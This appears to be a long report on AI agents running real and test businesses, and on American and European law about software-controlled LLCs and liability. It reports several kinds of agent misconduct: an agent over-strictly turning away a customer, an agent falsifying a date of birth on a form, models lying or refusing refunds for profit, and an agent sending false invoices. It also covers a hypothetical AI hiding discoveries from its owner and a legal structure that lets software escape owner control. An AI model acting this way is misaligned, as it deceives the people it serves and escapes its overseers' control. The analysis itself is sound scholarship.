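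All fifteen businesses lost money. Together they lost $2,742 on revenue of about $826, not counting the cost of running the models. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent so much on advertising that its businesses lost an average of $203 each. Astra's businesses lost an average of $89 each, and Astra won the contest without selling anything. Astra interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away a customer it could have served.

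The models also differed in what they would do without a human. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, although the rules were meant to exclude such help. Neon, the most independent of the three models, finished more tasks alone but twice typed a made-up date of birth into a sign-up form. Fable refused to do so, calling it "a false statement about identity". Forms that ask for a date of birth are designed for human applicants, so an agent has to stop, use a real person's details or lie.

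The fifteen businesses ran for just over three days, shortly before Christmas, so the ranking of the models is weak evidence of which model runs a business best. Most human founders take longer than that to make a profit. Fable turned 1.7 percent of advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 percent for a typical human-run business.

### Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, opened in April 2026 on a three-year lease. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna also designed the brand, set the opening hours and commissioned a muralist, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

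Luna made some beginner's mistakes. It ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026) and had trouble with staff schedules (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). It also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

The founders were right. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. A photograph from early December in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows $26,247.21 on the shop's screen. If that is the remaining balance, as seems likely, the shop lost money faster in the autumn than in its first five months. The shop had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the summer and was running on the newer, stronger Claude Fable 5.2 by December, but the change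 had not yet stopped the losses.

The shop's staff correct some of Luna's errors. Felix Carson, a clerk there, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that keeps a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because doing so would leave the shop floor empty. Carson still considers Luna a decent manager and flexible about time off.

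In August, the dismissal of a worker managed by Luna produced headlines about robot bosses. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and for months it gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its records for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

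It is hard to tell how much Luna decides alone. SFGate's reporter thought humans had to approve every decision, but *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art deals and schedule changes that no human approved first. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, but this one is plausible. Humans probably leave routine purchases to Luna and step in when a tool breaks or someone might lose a job.

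If the store failed, creditors such as the landlord and the workers would have to seek their money from Andon Labs, although the post says the failure would be Luna's.

### The people behind the agents

Andon Labs has a second AI-run shop, a café in Stockholm. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that its agent, Mona, handles everything from Swedish permit filings to stocking coffee beans. Fortune reports that a lead agent there directs other agents that handle purchasing and customer messages, and that it advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. Agents can evidently do much of a manager's office work, including dealing with officials.

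The steps that still needed a person, such as Crawford's identity check and Andon Market's lease and employment contracts, mostly involved identity or legal commitment. Software has been able to fill in these forms for years, but a bank, a landlord or an employee wants somebody who can be found and made to pay, and a more capable model wouldn't change that.

Human backing also makes the results look safer than they might otherwise be. Bottleneck Labs could cancel the false invoices, and Andon Labs guarantees its workers' pay whatever Luna does. Most of Project Vend's customers worked for the company that made the model. None of these trials tested how an agent would deal with a lawsuit, or with creditors when the money had run out and nobody would add more. Andon Labs now offers Pion, the platform behind its businesses, to outside users through a waiting list, so agents may soon run companies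 for owners who supervise them less closely.

For now, the cost of running the models discourages anyone from operating thousands of active companies. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of model time in three days, or about $400 per agent, which is more than some services charge to form an LLC. Unless such companies start to earn money, each new one would add to the owner's losses.

This limit doesn't apply to a company that hardly does anything. An LLC set up to hold one risky contract or send one batch of invoices needs an agent for only a few minutes and doesn't need to be profitable. The Qwen agent had no customers when it billed strangers for $12,350. Agents' poor business sense therefore offers little protection against the misuse of cheap companies, since an agent that can fill in forms and send email already has most of the skills needed for it.

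## Whether software may legally control a company

In all of these trials, a person or a human-owned firm backed the agent, but American law may not require this. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a founder can form an LLC, put a program in control of its decisions and then leave, and that the company will continue without an owner. No court seems to have ruled on such a company, and scholars disagree about how a judge would treat it.

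The question matters more if companies are cheap to form. An LLC is a legal person, so it can found other companies. A program that controlled one ownerless LLC could use it to form a thousand more, none of which would need a human founder.

### The zero-member LLC

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposes an LLC with no members as a legal form for software that earns and spends bitcoins without a bank account. The argument rests on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model law for US states. More than twenty states have based their LLC statutes on it, as Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*.

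Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. The founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody disputes that one person can do this.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as the program decides. Section 110 of RULLCA lets the agreement govern "the activities of the company and the conduct of those activities".
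3. The founder transfers the program's hardware, and any rights in its code, to the LLC. Section 402 recognises that people can transfer property to an LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC, not the program, is still the legal person, but the agreement makes the program's output count as the LLC's decision. The program can be simple, and Bayern suggests an automatic escrow service as one candidate. But a court must be able to establish what the program decided. An agreement that relied on an AI agent would have to specify which model's output counts, since an operator could run several copies that disagree.

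Most of the dispute is about the founder's withdrawal. Under section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". That period allows for ordinary gaps in membership, as in Bayern's example of a family company in which the last surviving parent has died and the operating agreement gives the children thirty days to take over.

Bayern argues that the founder can override the 90-day rule in the operating agreement. RULLCA lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, illegality or oppression, but not the 90-day rule. The official comment to the 2013 version also describes the dissolution rules as defaults, apart from those on dissolution by a court or by the state. On this reading, the agreement can extend the 90 days indefinitely. New York's separate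 statute allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

### Two LLCs that own each other

A founder who doesn't want to rely on that reading can use cross-ownership instead. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the program. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder leaves both. One LLC can be a member of another, so each company still has a member and the 90-day period never begins.

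In a similar situation, Section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation statute stops a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, since directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in power. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote anyway, because the agreements leave the decisions to the program.

The two arrangements differ in who can change the operating agreement. A zero-member LLC has no member to amend its agreement, so a drafting mistake could be permanent. In a cross-owned pair, each LLC is the other's sole member and by default can rewrite the other's agreement at any time. A program that decides for both companies could presumably rewrite the agreements meant to limit it. A founder who wanted lasting limits would have to restrict amendments, for example by requiring an outsider's approval, which RULLCA allows.

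Bayern also describes how a founder could keep human members but leave them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays twenty of them to promise to vote no. Using 1,000 strangers is far-fetched, but four friends who agreed not to interfere would have the same effect. A law requiring a human member would therefore not by itself put a human in charge.

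### Scherer's objections and Bayern's replies

Matthew Scherer argued against the zero-member LLC in a series of blog posts and a 2019 law review article. Bayern says the main criticism is that the idea is "too crazy for courts to tolerate", but Scherer also makes several arguments from the text of the statutes.

One dispute concerns the definition of an LLC. New York's statute defines it as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute elsewhere provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. Virginia lets an LLC start without members, as does RULLCA, which allows it so that lawyers can form "shelf" companies and keep them until a client needs one.

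Bayern is right that an LLC can exist without members, but it is less clear that it can do so permanently. A shelf company lacks members only until it gets its first member, and the 90 or 180 days give a company time to find a new one. Bayern concedes that shelf companies differ from companies that software runs permanently. A judge could let an operating agreement extend the time between members and still refuse to let the company go without them indefinitely.

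Scherer also argues that RULLCA allows only members and managers to manage an LLC. Bayern replies that this misreads the categories. The Act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so the two labels cover every LLC, including one with no members. That answers Scherer's argument, but calling a company with no members "member-managed" is awkward. Bayern has a better answer to Scherer's point that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her". Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, so the pronouns can't mean that every manager must be human.

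An operating agreement is a contract and needs parties, so it might seem to bind nobody once the last member leaves. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, suggest that the LLC itself could sign the agreement alongside the founder. Minnesota's statute also contemplates an operating agreement when the company has no members. An agreement to do whatever a program decides might also seem too vague to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

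These replies may keep the contract in effect, but they don't provide anyone to enforce it. If the program broke the agreement, the only party left with a right to complain might be the LLC, which the program controls.

Bayern points out that even if a court rejected all of this and held that the LLC had dissolved, the LLC would enter a winding-up period, which can last for years. During that time it could still hold property and bring lawsuits, and people who aren't members could run the winding-up, perhaps under a contract to follow the program. The purpose of winding up, however, is to settle a company's affairs and close it. It might give a program some time, but it would be a poor basis for a business intended to keep trading.

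Bayern's reply to the charge of absurdity is more practical. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who controls the owner and sue. Bayern asks what dissolving the LLC would achieve. The seller can hardly expect to get the house back and keep the money, and it is unclear how the neighbours have been wronged. Bayern also thinks courts would struggle to distinguish this LLC from one whose one human member always follows a program's advice, which is plainly legal.

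The example helps Bayern's argument because nobody in it has lost anything. A court seems more likely to hear a case about an ownerless LLC after the LLC has injured somebody and can't pay, and the judge would then have a stronger reason to question the arrangement. But even then, dissolving the LLC wouldn't produce any money to compensate the victim.

Bayern's argument has to succeed in only one state. Other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place that chartered it, so a founder could charter the company in the most permissive state. Cross-ownership looks safer than the zero-member LLC because it doesn't depend on a disputed reading of the dissolution rules. Both would fail if a court decided that LLC law requires a human somewhere in the chain of ownership, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

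### Corporations and their human directors

Corporations are less flexible because Delaware's section 141(b) requires each board member to be "a natural person", and other states have similar rules. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to examine what this requirement means for AI.

Parent, Inc. builds a tool, Orphan AI, that searches patent records for missing links between existing inventions, and tells it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI withholds some of its discoveries, sets up a new company called Orphan, Inc., and uses those discoveries to sell medical diagnostic software.

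Fagan thinks the hypothetical Orphan AI could not form the corporation under present law, because a corporation needs legal persons to oversee it. Orphan AI might in theory create an LLC without members, but Fagan is unsure whether one could lawfully last beyond 90 days. Fagan doesn't dismiss Bayern's reading of RULLCA, because legislators could have put the 90-day rule on the list of compulsory rules if they had wanted it to be compulsory.

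Fagan then supposes that the law does allow Orphan, Inc. to exist, and concludes that Parent would own it. Under accession, an old property doctrine, a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it came from, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. The doctrine would apply because Orphan, Inc. depends entirely on a tool that Parent made and discoveries that belong to Parent. Accession would give many otherwise ownerless companies an owner, but only if somebody could trace them. It fits less well when a founder has deliberately given up ownership, as in Bayern's procedure, than when a tool has started a company without the tool owner's knowledge.

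In *Algorithmic Entities*, UCLA law professor LoPucki (2018) disagrees that corporations need human directors and claims that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of "a large majority of the entity forms in most countries". In Delaware, the claim relies on section 141(a), under which a board manages the corporation except where its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If the certificate can eliminate the board, the corporation has no directors, so the rule that directors must be human does not apply.

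LoPucki tested this by forming a real Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. The state accepted the filing. That is evidence of what the filing office will accept, but it doesn't show that a court would agree. The test also replaced the human board with a company that a human could still control, so it didn't put software in charge.

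LoPucki proposes removing the human by using a pair of corporations that manage each other. The subsidiary issues all its shares to the parent, and the parent issues none. Because some courts have treated founders as the owners of a corporation that never issued shares, LoPucki would make the founder a company too, which would give up any claim and then dissolve. Fagan examines similar rules in the Model Business Corporation Act, which let shareholders agree to have no board, and concludes that humans still ultimately have control because they manage whichever company holds the shares. LoPucki's pair avoids this by making control circular. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the law would allow circular control, as it is with Bayern's two LLCs.

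LoPucki has another argument that doesn't need a circle. Some people work as nominee directors, who do as a client instructs. Press reports of leaked records named two people who had each held more than 4,000 directorships. A program could hire such a director, and LoPucki would still count the company as algorithmic. In nearly every country, directors who merely follow orders breach their duty to act in the company's interests, but LoPucki notes that the practice is common. Requiring a human director is therefore a weak guarantee of human judgment, though it still has some value because it gives courts a named person to question.

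The position abroad gives LoPucki's broad claim only partial support. Bayern and colleagues compared Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in 2017:

| Form | Human requirement | Room for control by software |
|---|---|---|
| German GmbH (limited company) | Directors must be human | Most scholars accept a company without members only for a transitional period |
| Swiss corporation or GmbH | At least one human director or managing officer | Software can run the business, but the directors may be liable for its decisions |
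| UK company | At least one human director | Software can't have the company to itself |
| UK limited liability partnership | None, and both of the required two members can be companies | The members can agree to adopt a program's decisions |

The UK partnership comes closest to an American LLC. If both members left, a creditor could ask a court to wind up the partnership, and the registry could eventually strike it off because no member would remain to approve its accounts. Bayern and colleagues therefore think the partnership would be more stable with two corporate members than with none.

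### What DAO statutes add

Several legislatures have already approved companies that run partly on code, to accommodate blockchain-based groups called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise DAOs, and Wyoming lets them register as LLCs. Tennessee lets an LLC manage itself through smart contracts, and Vermont has a type of LLC that can arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology".

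These laws support Bayern's argument about the operating agreement, because they make it hard to claim that letting software make a company's decisions is contrary to the idea of an LLC. The Marshall Islands also gives founders an option outside the United States. But a smart contract carries out rules that people wrote in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses what to do, so a legislature that has accepted smart contracts has not necessarily accepted AI agents.

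The DAO statutes help much less with the founder's withdrawal. In Tennessee, at least one member must sign the formation papers. An agent that holds a DAO's voting tokens in a cryptocurrency wallet might cast most of the votes, but that wouldn't legally make it a member, for the same reason that OtoCo's wallet addresses may not be members. Tennessee's general definition of a "person" includes companies, so one DAO could probably found another.

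Delaware's draft AIC bill and a bill in Argentina would address AI-run companies directly, so founders would not have to adapt rules written for other purposes.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some states have moved in the other direction. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny legal personhood to AI, declare that it can't be conscious, or include related provisions. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* reports that four states have passed such bills: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

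The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood". It doesn't revoke the status of any business entity that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. With or without that clause, an ordinary LLC should have legal personhood even if an AI agent runs it, because the LLC itself is not an AI.

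Utah's wording is broader. Under the Utah Code (2024), a governmental entity may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI. The definition of legal personhood covers the rights and duties of "a person other than an individual", so it includes the legal personhood that companies have. Under the Utah Code (2026), governmental entities include courts, the legislature and any public body that makes rules or decides cases.

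Utah's statute forbids recognising personhood in AI but doesn't mention companies that AI controls. Somebody suing a zero-member LLC there could still argue that the company is only a shell around a program, so a court that lets it own a house is recognising the program as a person. The argument has some appeal, because the company would have no human left to represent. It would be much weaker against an LLC with a human member, and almost every agent-run company so far probably has one.

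The drafters mostly had things like rivers and weather in mind, so they had little reason to consider who manages an LLC. At Idaho's hearings in 2022, Representative Tammy Nichols talked about a tree that owns itself, an orangutan with personhood and a robot brothel. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces Washington state's bill to a local vote that gave a river legal rights. That bill has the same list of eleven prohibited categories as bills in South Carolina and Missouri, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

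Some lawmakers were concerned about liability. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill to ban AI personhood, which passed the state's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Such a ban prevents a company from naming its software as the legally responsible party, but not from giving the software an LLC with $3,000 in the bank, which can leave an injured customer in much the same position.

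Tennessee shows how little laws on AI personhood conflict with laws on who may manage an LLC. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed Senate Bill 837 that month, excluding AI from the definition of legal personhood. An LLC in Tennessee can still let software manage it.

Utah's law may not survive in its present form. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has sued the state, calling the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face" in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026.

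A bill in Ohio, where Manfred's company is registered, would go further by denying AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. This could block an LLC whose papers name an AI as its manager. It might have little effect on an LLC whose human owner leaves every decision to an agent, because that owner is already the legal manager and the company could comply without changing how it runs.

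## Who is liable when an agent-run company causes harm

Someone whose kitchen has burnt down wants to know whom to sue, and may not care whether an agent's control of the company is legally secure. Courts have little experience with AI agents, but they have often dealt with careless businesses and dangerous goods, and most of that law still applies when software runs the business.

Suppose the kettle shop starts selling phone chargers, and its agent buys 500 from a factory abroad. Three customers complain that their chargers got hot enough to scorch a table. The agent sends refunds, marks the messages as resolved and keeps selling the chargers. No human reads the complaints. The next customer's charger starts a fire that does $200,000 of damage. The shop is an LLC with $3,000 and no insurance. Its owner paid a freelancer to set up the agent, which runs on a large developer's model.

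The customer could sue five parties under American law, together or separately:

| Defendant | Legal basis | What the customer must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Selling a defective product, or negligence | A defect that caused the fire, or carelessness about the complaints | The customer misused the charger |
| Its owner | The owner's own negligence or instructions, or veil piercing | The owner's part in the harm, or abuse of the company form | The company sold the charger, and the owner did not |
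| The freelancer | Negligence | A careless set-up that led to the fire | The instructions were lawful and the result unforeseeable |
| The model's developer | Negligence or product liability | A careless or defective design that led to the fire | Software is not a product, and the shop chose how to use it |
| The charger's maker | Product liability | A defect that existed at the factory and caused the fire | The charger was sound when it left |

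### The company

The claim against the company is the easiest to win. A business that sells a defective product is generally liable for the harm the product causes, even if the business was careful. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), an article about tracing fault through AI systems, cites this rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The rule covers commercial sellers of "tangible personal property", which includes chargers, and it applies whether a person or an AI agent read the complaints.

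The complaints do matter if the customer also alleges negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Under a classic test from a 1947 case, a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose withdrawing the charger would have cost the shop $1,500 in sales, and three complaints suggested a one in 50 chance of a $200,000 fire. The expected loss is $4,000, so the shop should have withdrawn the charger. Before the first complaint, the chance might have looked more like one in 10,000. The expected loss would then have been $20, and selling the charger would have been reasonable.

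An LLC can be careless only through the people or systems that act for it, so the customer also needs a rule that attributes their acts to the company. The law treats an AI agent as its user's tool, and the chatbot case *Moffatt v Air Canada* shows how that principle can make a company liable.

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that stated the opposite, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal described the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website", so its answers were the airline's own statements, as if they had appeared on a fixed page.

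That did not make the airline liable automatically. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Relying on it caused a loss.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Because the airline was at fault for how it ran its software, the tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot knew or meant.

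The case is a fairly weak precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada neither explained its argument nor provided any information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared company would have defended itself better, though it is hard to see what argument would have won. If the shop's agent had assured a worried customer that the heat was normal, a court would very probably treat that as the shop's statement. Ignoring a complaint is a little different, because silence isn't a statement. But the inbox belongs to the shop, and a shop that leaves safety complaints to software still has to take reasonable care that someone or something deals with them.

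### The defence that California removed

A company could accept all this and still argue that the agent's independent decision was the real cause of the fire. California's legislators had this argument in mind when they considered the bill AB 316. According to a California Legislature analysis, tort law, the law of civil wrongs, allows defences when harm has an independent cause, and an AI's decisions may not trace directly to human oversight.

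California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The shop, the freelancer and the developer all fit that description. The owner might not, because an owner who left everything to the LLC could argue that the LLC, not the owner, used the AI.

AB 316 is simple, but it may be less powerful than its simplicity suggests. It removes a defence without creating a new claim, so the customer must still prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A lawyer who can't argue that the agent did it by itself can therefore make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Three complaints about overheating make that argument weak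 here, but it would be much stronger if the agent had done something bizarre without any warning.

### The owner

Owning a company does not make someone liable for its debts, but owners are still liable for their own wrongs. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which almost all states follow on this point, shareholders are answerable for their "own acts or conduct", as *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015), a study of veil-piercing cases, notes. The word "solely" in Delaware's rule for LLC members sets the same limit.

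An owner who read the complaints and told the agent to keep selling would face a serious risk of liability. The customer would have to prove the instruction, which is often easier with an agent than with a human employee because people usually instruct agents in writing. A general order such as "never withdraw a product that makes money" might also make the owner liable if the owner could have foreseen the harm.

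It is harder to sue an owner who gave no such instruction. The customer would have to show that the owner personally owed a duty to supervise the agent and was careless in leaving safety complaints to it. The owner would reply that running the shop was the company's job. Kolt describes it as a challenge to hold a human founder vicariously liable for autonomous agents, meaning liable for the agents' acts rather than the founder's own. A negligence claim avoids some of that difficulty by focusing on the founder's decision to leave the agent unsupervised, but I am not confident the customer would win.

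Roman law drew a similar line for enslaved people who traded with a fund called a *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master owed the whole debt if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise owed only up to the value of the fund. Masters therefore had a financial reason to stay out of the business. The owner of an agent-run shop has one too, because reading a complaint and misjudging it may be riskier than never opening the inbox.

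### How often courts pierce the veil

If the owner did nothing wrong personally, the customer can ask the court to pierce the veil. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined 1,583 American decisions on such requests, and courts had granted 40.2 percent of them. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* combined three later samples, covering 1986 to 2014, and found a lower rate:

| Decisions from 1986 to 2014 | Number | Share in which the court pierced |
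|---|---|---|
| All | 662 | 32.5% |
| Contract claims | 308 | 31.2% |
| Tort claims, such as injuries and fires | 100 | 21.0% |
| One individual owner | 199 | 38.7% |
| A parent company as owner | 142 | 20.4% |
| Court found too little capital | 99 | 87.9% |
| Court found that owner and company had mixed their money or affairs | 130 | 90.0% |

These figures come from reported cases in which a judge decided whether to hold the owner liable, so they leave out people who settled, gave up or never sued. They therefore don't show that a third of all unpaid victims succeed against the owner.

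The low rate for torts hurts the customer and is rather perverse, because a supplier can check the shop's finances before giving it credit, while the victim of a fire had no such chance. But *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* also reports a rival analysis that left out LLCs and separated fraud claims from the rest. It found that courts pierced the veil more often in tort cases (52.9 percent) than in contract cases (45.9 percent).

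The much more encouraging 87.9 percent figure probably overstates the chances of someone suing a shop with $3,000. Courts found too little capital in only 15 percent of the cases, and a judge who has decided to pierce the veil has every reason to list thin funding among the grounds. Courts presumably left the veil intact for many other thinly funded companies without making that finding.

In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owner deceived creditors or improperly took assets out of the company. Nobody deceived the customer who bought the charger about the shop's finances. The customer would have a stronger case if the owner had told the agent to move each day's takings into a personal account and leave $3,000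 behind.

Agents may make it harder to pierce a company's veil, because plaintiffs often rely on missing records and muddled accounts, and an agent can produce tidy minutes and separate books for almost nothing. An owner who ignored the company could then look scrupulous. Meow's recommended structure adds another obstacle, a parent company between the agent's LLC and the human. The customer would have to pierce the LLC's veil to reach the parent, then the parent's veil to reach the human.

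Even so, owners of small companies can't count on defeating a veil-piercing claim. *Disputing Limited Liability* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2010) considers what defendants can do to protect themselves from piercing and concludes: "Very little, apart from being very big." Thousands of companies with too little money to pay damages would be a much harder test of the piercing doctrine than one charger shop is.

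### The person who set the agent going

The freelancer doesn't own the shop, so they don't need its limited liability and aren't protected by it. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty of reasonable care. The customer would have to prove that the set-up was careless and that a careful one would probably have prevented the fire.

The agent's instructions would be the main evidence. Several models in Andon Labs' simulation lied or refused refunds to increase their bank balance. A freelancer who gave an agent running a real shop the same goal, with no rule for passing safety complaints to a human, would have difficulty arguing that the result was unforeseeable. Such a rule takes one sentence to write, so the burden of precaution (B in the negligence test) is close to zero.

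The freelancer would argue that "run the shop at a profit" is a lawful instruction and that the agent chose how to follow it. Mukherjee and Chang think this kind of defence can work because an agent's autonomy makes it harder to tell what the human could have foreseen. In California, AB 316 rules out the simplest version. A more promising defence is that the freelancer finished the job months ago and the owner was supposed to take over.

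It may also be unclear whose set-up failed. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical person who asks an agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' AIs, and some of the group end up using a defence contractor's network. Afterwards nobody can establish which AI authorised it. The charger shop could have a smaller version of this problem if different people had set up the agent that reads complaints and the agent that orders stock, and the two agents never exchanged a message.

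### The developer of the model

The developer probably has more money than all the other defendants combined, so the customer's lawyer will look hard for a claim against it. American courts have often refused to treat software as a product, reasoning that it supplies information and ideas. If a court takes that view, the customer has to claim negligence and show what the developer should have foreseen and done differently.

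Courts may be becoming more open to product-liability claims against AI providers. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed such a claim against a chatbot provider to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge distinguished the chatbot's design from what it wrote. The ruling did not decide whether the provider was liable, and Mukherjee and Chang warn that it may not extend to purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue in *Garcia*.

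If a court treated the model as a product, the customer would usually need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Comparing models could help show this. If one company's model reliably reports fire hazards to a human and another's marks them as resolved, the safer design is evidently possible.

The developer would still have good defences. It sold a general-purpose tool, the shop decided to leave that tool unsupervised, and the product that caught fire was a charger. If the developer had advertised its model for running shops without human help, it would find it harder to blame the shop for the lack of supervision. Otherwise, the customer's claim against the developer looks weak under current American law.

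### The maker of the charger

AI hardly affects the claim against the factory. The customer must prove that the charger was defective when it left the factory and that the defect caused the fire. The factory may deny the defect, or argue that the shop should bear some of the blame for ignoring three warnings. But the factory is abroad, and a customer who wins in an American court may never collect the money.

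The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with this problem directly. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

If the fire happened in Lyon and the factory is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from the importer or the factory's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the customer can claim from the fulfilment company, which is a business that handles at least two of storage, packing, addressing and dispatch. This could help the customer a lot when the company is a Delaware LLC with $3,000, because the firm that stored the chargers in France probably has assets and insurance. A distributor becomes liable if nobody higher up the chain can be identified in the EU and it fails to name such a party,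 or its own supplier, within a month. Online marketplaces can be liable on similar terms.

The defendant can't reduce the award by blaming a third party, so the factory would owe the full amount even if the shop's agent made things worse. In California, by contrast, AB 316 expressly preserves a defendant's ability to present evidence of other people's fault.

The directive also defines software as a product, while American courts are still divided on whether it is one. A model's developer can therefore be liable as a manufacturer. A developer that still controls the software cannot use the usual defence that the defect arose after the sale, and being able to send updates counts as control. The developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial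 activity is exempt.

The customer would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the fire, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which might include an agent's logs. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the customer shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

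Only humans can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work. If the charger had burnt down a restaurant, the company that owned the restaurant would need another legal basis for its claim.

The directive is also little help against the shop's owner, whose fault would be poor supervision rather than making or supplying a product. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with such claims. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. It put the proposal on its withdrawal list in February 2025 and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws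 Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Poland, which held the EU's rotating presidency in between, had expressed interest in continuing work on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Because the proposal was withdrawn, a customer who sues the owner in Lyon must rely on French law.

### Fault when no human made the decision

A claim for negligence or product liability can succeed without proof of what the agent intended, but other claims, such as fraud, generally require that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was. Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that such requirements could shield the use of AI from liability, because present AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do.

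Ayres and Balkin's solution is to use objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever anyone had in mind. They apply these standards to the people and companies behind the program and don't regard the program itself as the responsible actor. In the charger case, a court would ask whether a reasonable shop would have kept selling after three complaints, and it could answer without reading the agent's reasoning.

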